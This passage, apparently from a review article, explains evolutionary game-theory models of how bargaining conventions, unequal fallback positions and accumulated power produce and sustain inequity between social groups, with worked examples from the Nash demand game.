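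O'Connor also extends the argument beyond the division of a fixed resource. In a complementary coordination game, two people succeed only if they do different things, such as earning money and looking after the home. Watkins and Smead (2020), in a review of *The Origins of Unfairness*, use a version in which the person in the better role gets 3, the person in the worse role gets 1, and both get nothing if they choose the same role. Without markers, three quarters of the population end up choosing the better role and a quarter the worse one, and everyone averages 0.75. If people instead use gender to decide who does what, one gender gets 3 and the other gets 1 whenever a man and a woman meet, so even the disadvantaged gender earns more from these meetings than it would without the marker.

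This gives both sides a reason to use categories and makes the resulting inequality harder to undo. In the 3/5/7 game, by contrast, the side that gets 3 does no better than it would in a fractious population and clearly worse than it would under equal division, which is always available. Division of labour has no such equal outcome unless people take turns or compensate each other. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that taking turns would equalise payoffs over time but sacrifice the gains from specialising. Watkins and Smead doubt the book's further claim that gender arose to solve such problems. They argue that categories with three types coordinate more of the population than categories with two.

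The weaker form of O'Connor's thesis is that types alone can lead to lasting inequity, and the two-group analysis and the simulations establish this for the models. The stronger form is that inequity is the outcome to expect. O'Connor still defends this form in the abstract of her 2025 talk *Why Social Contracts Are Not Fair*, which states that once a model includes groups, "fairness is no longer the expected outcome". But two identical groups in the model of Axtell and colleagues most often reached equal division, so the stronger claim needs further support. In her 2022 paper, O'Connor draws much of that support from differences in power, group size and information. Each makes unequal conventions more likely, and she regards such differences as normal in real societies. Her argument there is therefore about types combined with other inequalities, not types alone.

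Critics may also object that the models contain little wrongdoing. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews considers the complaint that they give a "bloodless" account of oppression, which leaves out violence, terror and greed and seems to relieve oppressors of responsibility. The reviewer rejects this complaint as unfair to a book that sets out to explain how unfairness could arise. The reviewer also adds that real members of privileged groups did choose to exploit unfair conventions and still do.

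O'Connor accepts a similar limit. She thinks the models support the philosophers Carole Pateman and Charles Mills, who criticised social contract theory for ignoring the subordination of women and of non-white people. But Mills described an agreement among white people that excluded everyone else, and he cited the history of colonial conquest and slavery as evidence. In the basic two-type model, no agent can force a division on another.

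## The case that unequal shares follow unequal fallback positions

The basic two-type model also gives everyone the same fallback, while real bargainers often have different ones. If a professor and a graduate student abandon a joint paper, the professor has other papers to work on, but the student's career may depend on that one. An older explanation, which goes back to Nash, attributes unequal shares to such differences and requires neither visible markers nor accidents of history.

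### Nash's solution

Nash began with the properties that he thought any reasonable settlement should have. LaCroix and O'Connor list four:

- **Efficiency:** no other settlement would make one player better off without making the other worse off.
- **Symmetry:** players in identical positions get identical payoffs.
- **Invariance:** multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the settlement.
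- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** removing options that the players would not have chosen anyway does not change the settlement.

Nash proved that only one rule has all four properties. Under this rule, the players should choose the agreement that maximises (*u*1 − *d*1)(*u*2 − *d*2), where *u*1 and *u*2 are their payoffs if they agree and *d*1 and *d*2 are their disagreement points. Each bracket measures how much a player gains by agreeing.

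When the resource is 10 and payoffs equal shares, the rule maximizes the product (*x* − *d*1)(10 − *x* − *d*2), where *x* is player 1's share. The two factors always add up to 10 − *d*1 − *d*2, so their product is largest when they are equal. This gives player 1 a share of 5 + (*d*1 − *d*2)/2. Each player receives their own disagreement point, and they split the rest evenly.

| Disagreement points | Left to split | Player 1's share | Player 2's share |
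|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 and 2 | 5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 and 0 | 6 | 7 | 3 |

Each unit by which one player's fallback exceeds the other's adds half a unit to that player's share. Two players who both have a fallback of 4 still split equally, because only the difference between fallbacks affects the division.

Shares also depend on how people value the resource, so equal fallbacks guarantee equal shares only among people who value it in the same way. Suppose both fallbacks are zero, but player 1's payoff is the square root of the share, so each extra unit is worth less than the last. Player 1 then gets only a third of the resource.

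### Threats and secure positions

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) sets out the threat game from Nash's 1953 paper. Each player picks a threat, which is an action to carry out if talks fail, and the players then receive the Nash solution that results from those threats. At equilibrium, neither can get a better settlement by changing their threat.

A threat can increase a player's share even if carrying it out would hurt that player. Suppose both players would get 2 if talks failed, and player 1 commits to respond to failure with an action that would lower player 1's payoff by 1 and player 2's by 3. The disagreement points become 1 and −1, and player 1's share rises from 5 to 6. Player 1 never has to carry out the threat, but player 2 must believe that player 1 would.

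The disagreement point can also reflect a person's savings or good job rather than a threat. LaCroix and O'Connor relate these two readings to philosophers' distinction between power over others and power to act. Max Weber defined the first kind as the probability that someone can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Threats fit that definition, while a secure fallback is closer to the second kind because it lets people take risks that others cannot.

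Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky (1986) analyzed a game in which players take turns making offers and both lose from delay. What a player receives while the dispute continues acts as Nash's disagreement point. What a player could get by leaving for good affects the outcome only if it is more than they would otherwise get by settling. Suppose two players are dividing 10. A player who receives 4 throughout the dispute, against an opponent who receives nothing, ends up with about 7. A player who receives nothing during the dispute but could leave for a payoff of 4 ends up with about 5, because leaving would give them less than settling.

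### Bargaining in the household

The economists Marilyn Manser and Murray Brown (1980) and Marjorie McElroy and Mary Jean Horney (1981) applied Nash's solution to marriage. Each spouse's payoff depends on leisure and on goods that the couple buys or produces at home, and the disagreement point is what each could expect after a divorce. If the couple has 10 hours of free time to divide, and divorce would be worth the equivalent of 4 hours to the husband and 1 to the wife, he gets 6.5 hours and she gets 3.5.

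McElroy's later work made the disagreement point depend on wages, productivity at home, the chance of remarrying and other conditions outside the household. Shelly Lundberg (2008) argued that women's disagreement point tends to be lower because women earn less on average, more often have custody of the children and so share their income with them, and have worse prospects of remarriage than divorced men do.

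LaCroix and O'Connor think the housework of high-earning wives contradicts these models, since couples with equal bargaining power should divide the chores equally. But spouses with equal earnings can have unequal fallbacks. A wife who earns more than her husband may still do worse after a divorce if she expects to raise the children alone. The evidence therefore counts more against the version of the theory in which wages alone determine power than against the version that includes other causes. But if economists can always suppose some hidden difference in fallbacks, the broader version will fit any division of chores, so they need to measure fallbacks independently.

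### Learners who end up at Nash's division

H. Peyton Young, who later worked with Axtell on the dark and light agents, proved in 1993 that people who know much less than Nash's bargainers can reach the same division. In his *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining*, members of two separate populations meet in pairs and play the Nash demand game. Each player usually makes the best reply to a random sample of the other side's past demands, but occasionally makes a random demand by mistake. The stochastically stable convention is the Nash solution, or as close to it as the available demands allow.

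This happens because errors upset some conventions more easily than others. Suppose As normally demand *x* from Bs, who demand the remaining 10 − *x*, and some Bs mistakenly ask for 0.1 more. An A who sticks to *x* loses *x* − D each time this makes a bargain fail, while an A who asks for 0.1 less always gets an agreement. As therefore give way once the share of mistaken Bs in their sample exceeds 0.1/(*x* − D). By the same reasoning, Bs give way once the share of mistaken As exceeds 0.1/(10 − *x* − d). The table applies these formulas with D = 4 and d = 0.

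| Convention (A's share, B's share) | Errors by Bs that make As give way | Errors by As that make Bs give way |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 10% | 2% |
| 6, 4 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 7, 3 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 8, 2 | 2.5% | 5% |

A convention is only as secure as its weaker side, the one with more to lose from a failed bargain. At equal division, the Bs have much more to lose, so a few As demanding a larger share are enough to make them settle for less. When As get 8 and Bs get 2, the As have more to lose. The 7/3 convention is the hardest to upset because both sides stand to lose the same amount, and it is also the division that maximises Nash's product. This process doesn't require any B to know that As have a better fallback.

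The result requires demands to come in small steps, because a coarse menu may not include the Nash division. In the 3/5/7 game with d at 0, Bs abandon equal division when more than 40% of As demand High. As abandon the convention that gives them 7 when more than 2/(7 − D) of Bs demand Medium, which is 29% when D is 0 and 40% when D is 2. The stochastically stable convention is therefore equal division when D is below 2 and the unequal one that favours the As when D is above 2. At D = 2 the Nash solution is 6 and 4, halfway between these two conventions.

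Both sides must also be equally well informed. If one side samples more past demands than the other, it gets more than Nash's solution would give it.

Young also assumed that people who err are equally likely to make any demand. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* compares other assumptions in a related game where the two sides must name the same contract. People might err only in ways that would benefit them, or might make errors less often when they would lose more by them. Depending on how these assumptions are combined, the long-run division can be the Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, in which gains are proportional to the most that each side could hope for, or the Egalitarian solution, in which both sides gain the same amount over their fallback. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) reports that the division also depends on such assumptions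 in the Nash demand game itself. When people make errors less often if they would lose more by them, the Nash solution emerges in one case, and a new solution emerges when people err only in ways that would benefit them.

For a fixed resource with payoffs equal to shares, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and Egalitarian solutions all give the better-placed side 5 + (D − d)/2. They differ when people value the resource differently, as with the square-root payoffs above.

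Philosophers have found good, though not universal, support for a link between evolution and Nash's solution in these richer problems. Bruner (2018), in *Bargaining and the dynamics of divisional norms*, studied general rules for dividing things and found that the utilitarian rule, which maximises the sum of payoffs, had a privileged status. If one person benefits twice as much from each unit as the other, that rule gives the first person everything, while Nash's solution gives each of them half the units when both fallbacks are zero. Bruner (2020), in *Nash, bargaining and evolution*, found that evolution had a strong tendency to produce the Nash division when the two sides' positions differ. This result was sensitive to comprehensiveness, which roughly means that if a division is possible, so is any division that gives someone less.

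### Power between two groups of learners

Young's theorem identifies the convention that lasts longest, but not the one that two groups reach first. Bruner and O'Connor's *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration* (2016) addresses the second question. It models two groups that learn to bargain with each other when one has an advantage. The motivating example is academics of different rank who must divide the work and credit for a joint project. In O'Connor's lecture on the result, the groups follow replicator dynamics.

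The simplest variant gives one group a higher disagreement point. In the 3/5/7 game, this changes which demands are worth making. Suppose As have disagreement point D, and let *L*, *M* and *H* be the shares of Bs who demand Low, Medium and High. An A who demands Low still gets 3 every time. An A who demands Medium gets D if the B demands High and 5 otherwise, for an average of 5 − (5 − D) × *H*. This is more than 3 as long as *H* is below 2/(5 − D). An A who demands High gets 7 if the B demands Low and D otherwise.

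| When an A does better with | D = 0 | D = 1 | D = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium than Low | *H* below 0.40 | *H* below 0.50 | *H* below 0.67 |
| High than Low | *L* above 0.43 | *L* above 0.33 | *L* above 0.20 |
| High than Medium | *L* above 2.5 × *M* | *L* above 2 × *M* | *L* above 1.5 × *M* |

An A with no fallback gives up on Medium (5) when 40% of Bs demand High, while an A with a fallback of 2 holds out until two thirds of them do. The group with the better fallback also finds High worthwhile when fewer members of the other group demand Low. Even when every B demands High, an A who keeps demanding Medium loses only 1 unit per meeting with a fallback of 2, compared with 3 units with no fallback. O'Connor similarly explains the result by the fact that powerful people gain little from learning to make low demands. They move towards such demands more slowly, and meanwhile the other group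 learns to accommodate them.

The worked example in the previous section ended with every A demanding 7 and every B demanding 3. It also shows how much the outcome can change if only the Bs' disagreement point rises, from 0 to 2, while all the starting shares stay the same.

| Demand by a B | Average payoff with fallback 0 | Average payoff with fallback 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 3 |
| Medium | 2.5 | 3.5 |
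| High | 1.75 | 3.25 |

With the better fallback, Low goes from being the Bs' best demand to their worst, so Medium spreads among them instead. This makes High less rewarding for the As, and Medium soon spreads among them too. After five rounds, about 37% of As and 34% of Bs demand Medium, and both groups go on to equal division. In this case, a better fallback saves the Bs from the smaller share, though it does not give them the larger one.

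A difference in fallbacks can have a larger effect when the groups start out alike. Suppose both begin in the fractious mixture of 3/7 Low and 4/7 High, and As have a disagreement point of 2. As then earn about 4.14 on average from demanding High and still earn 3 from demanding Low, so High spreads among them at once. Bs then meet more High demands and turn to Low. With equal fallbacks, chance would have decided which group came out ahead.

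Bruner and O'Connor found that the group with the higher disagreement point, D, more often ends up demanding High, and that the gap between the groups widens as D rises. Once D exceeds 3 in the 3/5/7 game, the convention that disadvantages the stronger group disappears.

### Richer groups and groups that can walk away

The second variant gives one group a higher background payoff, meaning income or success it receives however the bargain turns out. O'Connor, in *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?*, gives the examples of husbands with more sources of income than their wives and established academics with more projects under way. As Bruner and O'Connor raised one group's background payoff, that group became more likely to get the larger share.

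Nash's solution has no such effect because, by its invariance property, adding the same constant to all of a player's payoffs, including the disagreement payoff, leaves the bargain unchanged. Learning can respond to that constant because a large background income makes the difference between good and bad bargains proportionally smaller. In the original worked example, where neither side had a fallback, Low went from 50% to 59.4% of Bs in one round. If every B also received 10 units from elsewhere, Low would earn 13 against an average of 12.525 and would reach only 51.9%. The richer group concedes more slowly, so the other group has longer to adjust.

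This advantage depends on the step-by-step replicator rule. A constant added to every payoff would not affect agents who choose the best reply to the past play they remember, because it does not change which demand would have done best. A higher disagreement point has a more robust effect because it changes the best replies.

In the third variant, people can decline to bargain, and one group has a better outside option. A senior academic might publish alone, or a man might be better able to afford to live by himself. The more this option is worth, the less likely the group is to end up with a poor share. If working alone is worth 3.5 to professors and 2 to students, a professor will not accept a share of 3 from a joint project, but a student will. In Wagner's model, hunting hare favoured equal division because it was worth the same to everyone, whereas an option worth more to one group removes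 only the convention that would disadvantage that group.

The effect has the same direction in all three variants, but for different reasons. A graduate student whose career depends on one paper is likely to be in a weaker position than a professor in all three ways.

### Where the two accounts part

Nash's solution gives a single division for each pair of disagreement points. The learning models allow several conventions, and power changes how likely each one is. The table compares the two approaches for the 3/5/7 game, with the stronger group's share first.

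| Disagreement points | Nash's solution | Conventions that learners can reach |
|---|---|---|
| D = d = 0 | 5, 5 | 5, 5; 7, 3; 3, 7 |
| D = 2, d = 0 | 6, 4 | 5, 5; 7, 3; 3, 7 (less likely than 7, 3) |
| D = 4, d = 0 | 7, 3 | 5, 5; 7, 3 |

The first row distinguishes the view that unequal shares follow unequal power from the view that types alone can produce them. Nash's solution gives equal shares when neither side has an advantage, so under it any inequality must come from a difference in fallback or in tastes. But two groups of learners with identical fallbacks can settle at 7 and 3.

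In the second row, the accounts differ on the effect of a modest advantage. On Nash's account, every stronger player gets a little more. Among learners, the stronger group may get 7, an equal share, or even 3. O'Connor notes that chance events in learning can leave the more powerful group worse off. The average across many societies could therefore be 6 without any society dividing things 6 to 4. This would require conventions that favour the stronger group to be 50 percentage points more common than those that favour the weaker one.

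Under Young's theorem, rare errors eventually lead learners to a convention close to Nash's division, but only over a very long time. Until then, a group may keep an advantage that its fallback does not explain, or lack one that its fallback would justify.

Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, found that subjects respond less to their bargaining position than theory predicts, so the laboratory evidence does not conclusively support Nash's theory.

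Power also affects the outcome differently in the two accounts. LaCroix and O'Connor point out that disagreement points in rational-choice models affect what the two bargainers choose, whereas in evolutionary models they affect how a whole population learns, and so which convention it reaches. In the first account, a woman with an excellent fallback should get a good deal from a husband with a poor one. In the second, she may meet a man who has learned from other women to expect the larger share, and her own fallback will help her only if it is good enough to make refusing worthwhile.

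## When only some members are powerful, and when advantage builds on itself

Young's theorem and the models of Bruner and O'Connor give every member of a group the same fallback. In real groups, fallbacks vary. Some women would do well after a divorce and some men would do badly, and a wealthy member of a poor minority can hire a lawyer when others cannot. Yet a good personal position does not always protect people from the treatment their group usually gets. In 1946, a Nova Scotia theatre violently ejected Viola Desmond, an elite member of the local Black community, from its unofficially white-only section, and a court then convicted her of not paying theatre tax.

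LaCroix and O'Connor, who discuss her case, asked how a convention that treats a whole group alike could arise when the group's members differ in power. Their model covers only what people learn to demand, not the kind of force used against Desmond. It has two equal groups, A and B, with 10, 20, 40 or 100 people in total. Everyone follows best reply to memory, with a memory of 5, 10, 15 or 20 encounters. They start with no memories, so their first demands are random.

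LaCroix and O'Connor used the 4/5/6, 3/5/7 and 2/5/8 games and ran the simulation 1,000 times for each combination of settings. They left out random errors, which they found made little difference, so a population that reaches a convention stays there permanently. The smallest populations ran for 10,000 rounds and the largest for 50 million, long enough for every run to settle. The results therefore show how often each convention is the first one the two groups reach.

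### How one better fallback can reverse a convention

The two-player example from the first section shows how a fallback can change what people learn. When neither player had a fallback in that 4/5/6 game, Player 1 demanded Low and Player 2 demanded High in every later round.

Now suppose Player 1 receives 4 whenever bargaining fails. Demanding Low also earns 4, so Player 1 no longer loses anything by asking for more. Against the one Medium and three High demands that Player 1 remembers, Low and High would each have earned 16, and Medium would have earned 17 (5 from the Medium demand and 4 from each failure). The table shows one path the game can take from there, with the oldest memory first and the best scores in bold.

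| Round | Player 1 remembers | Low, Medium, High would have earned | Player 1 demands | Player 2 remembers | Low, Medium, High would have earned | Player 2 demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M, H, H, H | 16, **17**, 16 | Medium | L, L, L, L | 16, 20, **24** | High |
| 2 | H, H, H, H | **16**, **16**, **16** | High (by chance) | L, L, L, M | 16, **20**, 18 | Medium |
| 3 | H, H, H, M | 16, **17**, 16 | Medium | L, L, M, H | **16**, 15, 12 | Low |
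| 4 | H, H, M, L | 16, **18**, **18** | High (by chance) | L, M, H, M | **16**, 15, 6 | Low |
| 5 | H, M, L, L | 16, 19, **20** | High | M, H, M, H | **16**, 10, 0 | Low |
| 6 | M, L, L, L | 16, 20, **22** | High | H, M, H, H | **16**, 5, 0 | Low |

From here on, Player 1 always demands High and Player 2 always demands Low, the reverse of the original convention. LaCroix and O'Connor reach the same outcome through slightly different steps, because they value Medium at 17 instead of 20 for Player 2 in the second round.

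The outcome depends on how Player 1 breaks the tie in round 2. If Player 1 happens to pick Low or Medium, the two settle on equal division. So Player 1 has a one in three chance of getting the larger share and a two in three chance of getting half. The convention that was certain without a fallback no longer occurs.

### One powerful member

In the main version of the model, all the As and most of the Bs have a disagreement point of 0, and a few Bs have a higher one, D. LaCroix and O'Connor raised D from 0 to half a unit above the Low demand (4.5 in the 4/5/6 game).

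In a population of 10, a single powerful B was enough to help the whole group, even though the other four Bs had the same fallback as every A. When D was 0, each group was equally likely to come out ahead. As D rose, more runs ended with every B demanding High, and fewer ended with the Bs demanding Low.

One powerful B can help the ordinary Bs demand more because As apply what they learn from the powerful B to all Bs. With five Bs, about one in five of the demands an A remembers came from the powerful one. In the 4/5/6 game, Medium beats Low only if fewer than a fifth of opponents demand High, since 5 × (1 − *H*) has to be more than 4. If the powerful B always demands High, a typical A is already at that threshold, and one more High demand from any other B makes Low the best reply. The As then start to demand Low from all Bs, and the ordinary Bs learn that they can demand High, which makes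 the As' initially mistaken expectation about them true.

The powerful B is also likely to be demanding from the start. Opening demands are random, so roughly a third are Low, a third Medium and a third High. Against that mixture, someone with no fallback earns on average 4 by demanding Low, 3.33 by demanding Medium and 2 by demanding High. Someone with a fallback of 4.5 earns 4, 4.83 and 5 from the same demands, and so does best with High.

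The effect was strongest when D was 4 or 4.5, because powerful Bs then have nothing to gain from demanding Low. It also appeared at much lower values, where a powerful B does best by following whatever convention emerges, because these Bs still hold out a little longer before giving in and the As learn from that.

One powerful person matters less in a larger group, because fewer of the other side's memories are of that person. But when LaCroix and O'Connor kept the proportion the same, making 4 of 20 Bs powerful instead of 1 of 5, the effect was even stronger.

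Sometimes a powerful member did not help the group. In large populations with long memories, some runs ended with every A demanding High and every B demanding Low, except for one powerful B with a fallback of 4.5 who always demanded Medium or High. When all As demand High, either demand gives this B 4.5, which is better than the 4 it would get by demanding Low. The As have no reason to change because such Bs are too rare. If powerful Bs choose between Medium and High at random, High remains the best demand for As until about 29% of Bs do this. A few powerful people can influence which convention forms, but they may be unable to overturn one that already exists.

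O'Connor gives the example of a few men who use violence to gain an advantage in the household. Women who have learned to ask little of violent men may then ask little of other men too, so men who would never hit their wives could also end up with less housework.

### Groups that differ only on average

In a second version, power varies among the members of both groups. LaCroix and O'Connor drew disagreement points from bell curves centred on 3 for one group and 2 for the other, and redrew any value below 0 or above 4.5. They varied the spread of the curves, which determines how much the two groups overlap. If the standard deviation is 1, the weaker group's member has the higher disagreement point in about a quarter of pairs with one member from each group.

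The group with the higher average still got the larger share more often. Its lead was biggest when the groups barely overlapped, and it shrank as the spread grew. The lead was also generally smaller with long memories and in large populations, which reach equal division more often.

This version is the closest match to the puzzle of wives who earn more than their husbands. Suppose a woman's fallback is worth 3.5 and her husband's is worth 2. Nash's solution gives her 5.75 of the 10 units. But if men in her society have learned to demand 6 from women, she gets 4 by giving in and only 3.5 by refusing, so she does best to give in, although she is more powerful than he is. If her fallback were worth more than 4, she would do better to refuse, so the explanation works only for women whose fallback is better than their husbands' but still worth less than what they get by giving in.

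### Prejudice and personal acquaintance

LaCroix and O'Connor next checked whether the result depends on their simplest assumptions, including the assumption that people have no initial prejudice against the other group. They gave agents who had not yet met anyone from the other group a chance of up to 25% of demanding High instead of choosing at random. When only the group with powerful members had this bias, the other group did much worse. When only the weaker group had it, the bias partly offset the effect of power, though in many cases the powerful group still came out ahead. When both were biased, the powerful group had a clear advantage. Although the bias affected only first encounters, it changed the outcomes considerably.

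A more serious objection is that people can tell individuals apart, so an A might learn to give in to one powerful B without giving in to the rest. LaCroix and O'Connor therefore gave each agent a separate memory for every partner, which it supplemented with memories of others of the partner's type only to fill gaps. With a memory of 10 encounters, an agent who had met a partner four times would also consider its six latest encounters with others of that type.

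Each pair could now develop its own convention, but ordinary Bs still benefited. In a population of 40, they did almost as well as the powerful Bs until D became so high that powerful Bs would never demand Low. Even then, ordinary Bs ended up demanding High more often than any other amount. First impressions seem to be enough to help ordinary Bs, because an A who has dealt with a powerful B approaches the next B more cautiously, and the new B responds by asking for more. The effect is larger in bigger populations, where people take longer to get to know one another.

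Married people do most of their bargaining with one person, so in another version agents met at random for a set number of rounds and then stayed with one partner permanently. When they paired up at the start, the spillover vanished. Powerful Bs did well, but ordinary Bs did no better than As, because the As paired with them had never bargained with a powerful B.

The spillover returned when people mixed before settling down. After 100 rounds of mixing, with D at 4.5, 90% of powerful Bs and 31% of ordinary Bs ended up demanding High from their partners. The share for ordinary Bs is about twice what it would be if nobody had a better fallback. In a population of 40, 100 rounds gives each person only about five meetings. If 4 of the 20 Bs are powerful, the average A has met one powerful B before settling down.

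The gap between 90% and 31% also shows that personal power matters far more in a permanent partnership than when partners keep changing. This makes the model a weaker explanation of housework than of prices or wages, where people bargain with many strangers.

Finally, LaCroix and O'Connor gave both groups the same number of powerful members, 4 out of 20 each, but made the powerful Bs more visible. These Bs met As twice as often as other people did, but updated their own memories after only half of those meetings. The Bs as a whole still gained an advantage. LaCroix and O'Connor compare this to American media that often depict white people as wealthy and Black people as poor. A group's advantage comes from how often the other side encounters or hears about its powerful members, rather than how many it has.

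### When today's share becomes tomorrow's power

All these models keep fallbacks fixed. In reality, people who get more today can save more, so they are better off if a bargain fails tomorrow. O'Connor's 2019 book includes models with this feedback. In O'Connor's later summary of the rule, a group that gains a bargaining advantage becomes richer, which raises its disagreement point in later bargains and makes further advantages more likely.

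In these models one group always ended up with a lasting advantage over the other, whereas in the basic two-type model the groups often reach equal division. Groups that started with more power were very likely to keep it. The abstract of *Power and the Evolution of Inequity*, a chapter in O'Connor's book, describes the effect as compounding.

Even with feedback, an advantage can fade. Suppose each side's fallback is always half of what it received last time. If one side starts with 7 and the other with 3, their fallbacks are 3.5 and 1.5. Two bargainers who followed Nash's solution would next divide the resource 6 to 4, then 5.5 to 4.5, then 5.25 to 4.75, moving toward an equal split.

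Groups that have already learned a convention, by contrast, keep dividing 7 to 3 in the 3/5/7 game, since nobody gains by changing demands alone, so the gap in fallbacks persists too. The gap also makes the convention harder to overturn. When neither side has a fallback, 29% of Bs could move the As to equal division by holding out for it, but when As have a fallback of 3.5 it takes 57%, because As then lose less when a bargain fails. With the feedback, each B gives up 1.5 units by holding out instead of 3, but about twice as many Bs have to do it.

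This supports a remark in O'Connor's lecture slides that unfair systems may be harder to disrupt when the unfairness itself creates differences in power. She concludes that appeals to fairness should come with changes in material circumstances, such as redistributing wealth.

LaCroix and O'Connor suggest that a few powerful members could win their whole group an economic advantage, which would then give every member a better fallback, and so more power, in later bargains. They connect this to Okin's argument that inequalities inside and outside marriage perpetuate each other.

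Feedback also makes the rival explanations hard to tell apart. If one group has worse fallbacks and smaller shares, the fallbacks may have caused the shares, or an accidental convention may have produced both. Watkins and Smead think that power and historical precedent are more plausible causes of most real inequality than the differences in group size and learning speed that O'Connor also studies. They mention apartheid, under which a powerful minority oppressed the majority. Feedback helps explain why precedent matters so much, since an advantage gained by conquest could survive long after the conquest ended.

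### Rich and poor without social types

A wealth gap can also grow between people who carry no visible marker. Klein, Marx and Scheller (2020), in *Rationality in context*, simulated 100 agents who bargained in random pairs over 4 units per round. An agent could ask for 3 units or settle for 1. If both asked for 3, they got nothing and tried again the next round. Once one of them settled for 1, they split the resource 3 to 1 for their remaining rounds together. If both settled at once, they shared it equally. Each pair stayed together for 10 to 20 rounds, then everyone changed partners. An agent's strategy was its toughness, the number of rounds it would keep asking for 3 units before settling.

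Some agents gave in immediately and some never gave in. Others chose whatever toughness seemed most profitable given their beliefs about the others, and a fourth kind did the same, except that they refused to give in during one pairing out of ten. The rest became slightly tougher after each win and slightly softer after each loss.

Agents who gave in at once earned the least on average. But when Klein and colleagues made everyone pay a cost of living, these agents often survived best, because they had an income from the first round. Agents who ran out of money left the simulation, and copies of randomly chosen survivors replaced them. Giving in at once helped agents survive as long as the cost was between about 0.3 and 1.1 units per round. Above that, the 1 unit they could count on was too little to live on, and most of them died out.

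Klein and colleagues then gave some agents an extra 50 units at the start, while the others began with between 5 and 20. If two agents who never give in meet for 15 rounds, at a living cost of 1 unit per round, each loses 15 units, which would ruin many poor agents but hardly affect a rich one. At moderate living costs, therefore, caution helped the poor to survive and made no difference to the rich. The average gap in wealth grew from 50 to 85 units, and the rich ended up tougher than the poor, although both had begun with the same mix of strategies. This difference arose because poor agents who took risks were more likely to drop out, not because individual poor agents became more cautious.

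Holding out also brings information. The agent who holds out longer sees exactly when the other gives in, while the one who gives in first learns only that the other would have held out longer. Agents who occasionally refused to give in always earned more than those who maximised their expected payoff every time. To test why, Klein and colleagues added agents who behaved in the same way but ignored what they learned while refusing. These earned less, so part of the advantage came from the information. In *Poor Rationality*, a conference abstract on the same project, Klein and Marx stress that the poor therefore systematically misjudge what they could gain from riskier strategies. They describe the resulting inequality as a self-sustaining equilibrium.

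Wealth works differently here from a disagreement point in the Nash demand game, because rich and poor agents alike get nothing while they disagree. Savings matter only by letting an agent survive the wait. The two approaches still support each other. Klein and colleagues show why poor people might bargain more cautiously without being less rational, and LaCroix and O'Connor show how people could come to expect the same caution from anyone in a mostly poor group.

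### Avoiding dominant partners

People in these models cannot choose whom they bargain with, which makes it easy for the powerful to keep their advantage. *Avoiding the bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when people can avoid the powerful. In its version of the hawk-dove game, a dove gets 0.4 against a hawk and 0.6 against another dove, and a fight between two hawks is normally the worst outcome for both. To represent power, the study ranked everyone and gave the higher-ranked of two fighting hawks a prize, which it varied from 0 to the best payoff in the game.

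In each encounter, one agent was the host and the other the visitor. Agents did not belong to groups, but they could behave differently in each role. They learned by repeating what had worked. When power made no difference, they settled on a convention, such as visitors playing hawk and hosts playing dove, which avoided fights and gave everyone a turn in the better role.

When agents met at random, the convention held despite small differences in power. Once the prize reached 0.4, the top-ranked agent, who wins every fight, gained nothing by playing dove against a hawk and began to play hawk all the time. As the prize grew, more agents did the same. In a population of 20, the convention collapsed when the prize was about 0.7, and the top half always played hawk while the bottom half always played dove. These two classes formed without any visible marker.

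When agents could choose whom to visit, most of them kept the convention no matter how large the prize was. They learned not to visit agents who always fought, and looked for hosts they outranked. The agents who always fought could still visit others and win, but hardly anyone visited them, and they never made up more than about 20% of the population.

Foley and colleagues then let an agent's rank depend on its accumulated payoffs, so that success brought power, as in O'Connor's feedback models, but no agent kept a lasting lead. Agents who cooperated well attracted visitors and rose in rank, but then became aggressive. Others stopped visiting them, so they earned less and lost their power. Individuals kept rising and falling, the convention held for the population overall, and long-term inequality disappeared. This result required both partner choice and changing ranks. Without partner choice,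 nobody could isolate the aggressive agents, and with fixed ranks, those agents kept their power even when isolated.

Partner choice worked against equal division in the simulations of D'Arms and colleagues, where greedy people used it to avoid one another. In the hawk-dove model, exploited people can also remember and avoid the individuals who exploit them. It is less clear whether this protection extends to social types, because someone who avoids a whole type, rather than one bully, may have few partners left.

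In O'Connor's model of scientific collaboration, according to the reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, people who get less credit for joint work with the other group tend to collaborate within their own. But a small group offers fewer partners, and if the other group has more resources, some members of the small group accept an unfair share anyway. The same reviewer reports O'Connor's suggestion that gender inequality grew larger in societies that relied on hunting big game or farming with ploughs, where one gender could restrict access to food and women could hardly avoid the people who controlled it.

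## Whether inequity arises from a neutral start, and how long it lasts

Unequal fallbacks push a convention in one group's favour, and feedback can keep it there. Researchers disagree about whether inequity can also arise between two groups of equal size with the same fallbacks and no habits or beliefs that favour either. In the simulations of Axtell and colleagues, one group could still come to take 70% of every pie it shared with the other. The physicist Gérard Weisbuch rebuilt their model in *Persistence of discrimination* and concluded that learning can preserve such a convention but never creates one from an unbiased start. Axtell and colleagues proved that equal division prevails in the long run, while Weisbuch treats an unequal convention as permanent.

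### Neutral starting points

In the simplest neutral start, a third of each group demands Low, a third Medium and a third High. With no fallback, a Low demand always succeeds, a Medium demand succeeds in two thirds of encounters and a High demand in one third. The table shows what each demand earns on average, with the best in bold. For best reply to memory, the percentages in brackets are the shares of agents who would choose each demand next if every agent remembered ten random demands.

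| Game | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/5/6 | **4** (79%) | 3.33 (20%) | 2 (1%) |
| 3/5/7 | 3 (31%) | **3.33** (59%) | 2.33 (10%) |
| 2/5/8 | 2 (4%) | **3.33** (71%) | 2.67 (26%) |

Agents differ because the ten random demands each one remembers rarely split evenly among Low, Medium and High. In the 3/5/7 game, an agent who remembers five High demands and a mix of Low and Medium ones will demand Low, although Medium does best on average.

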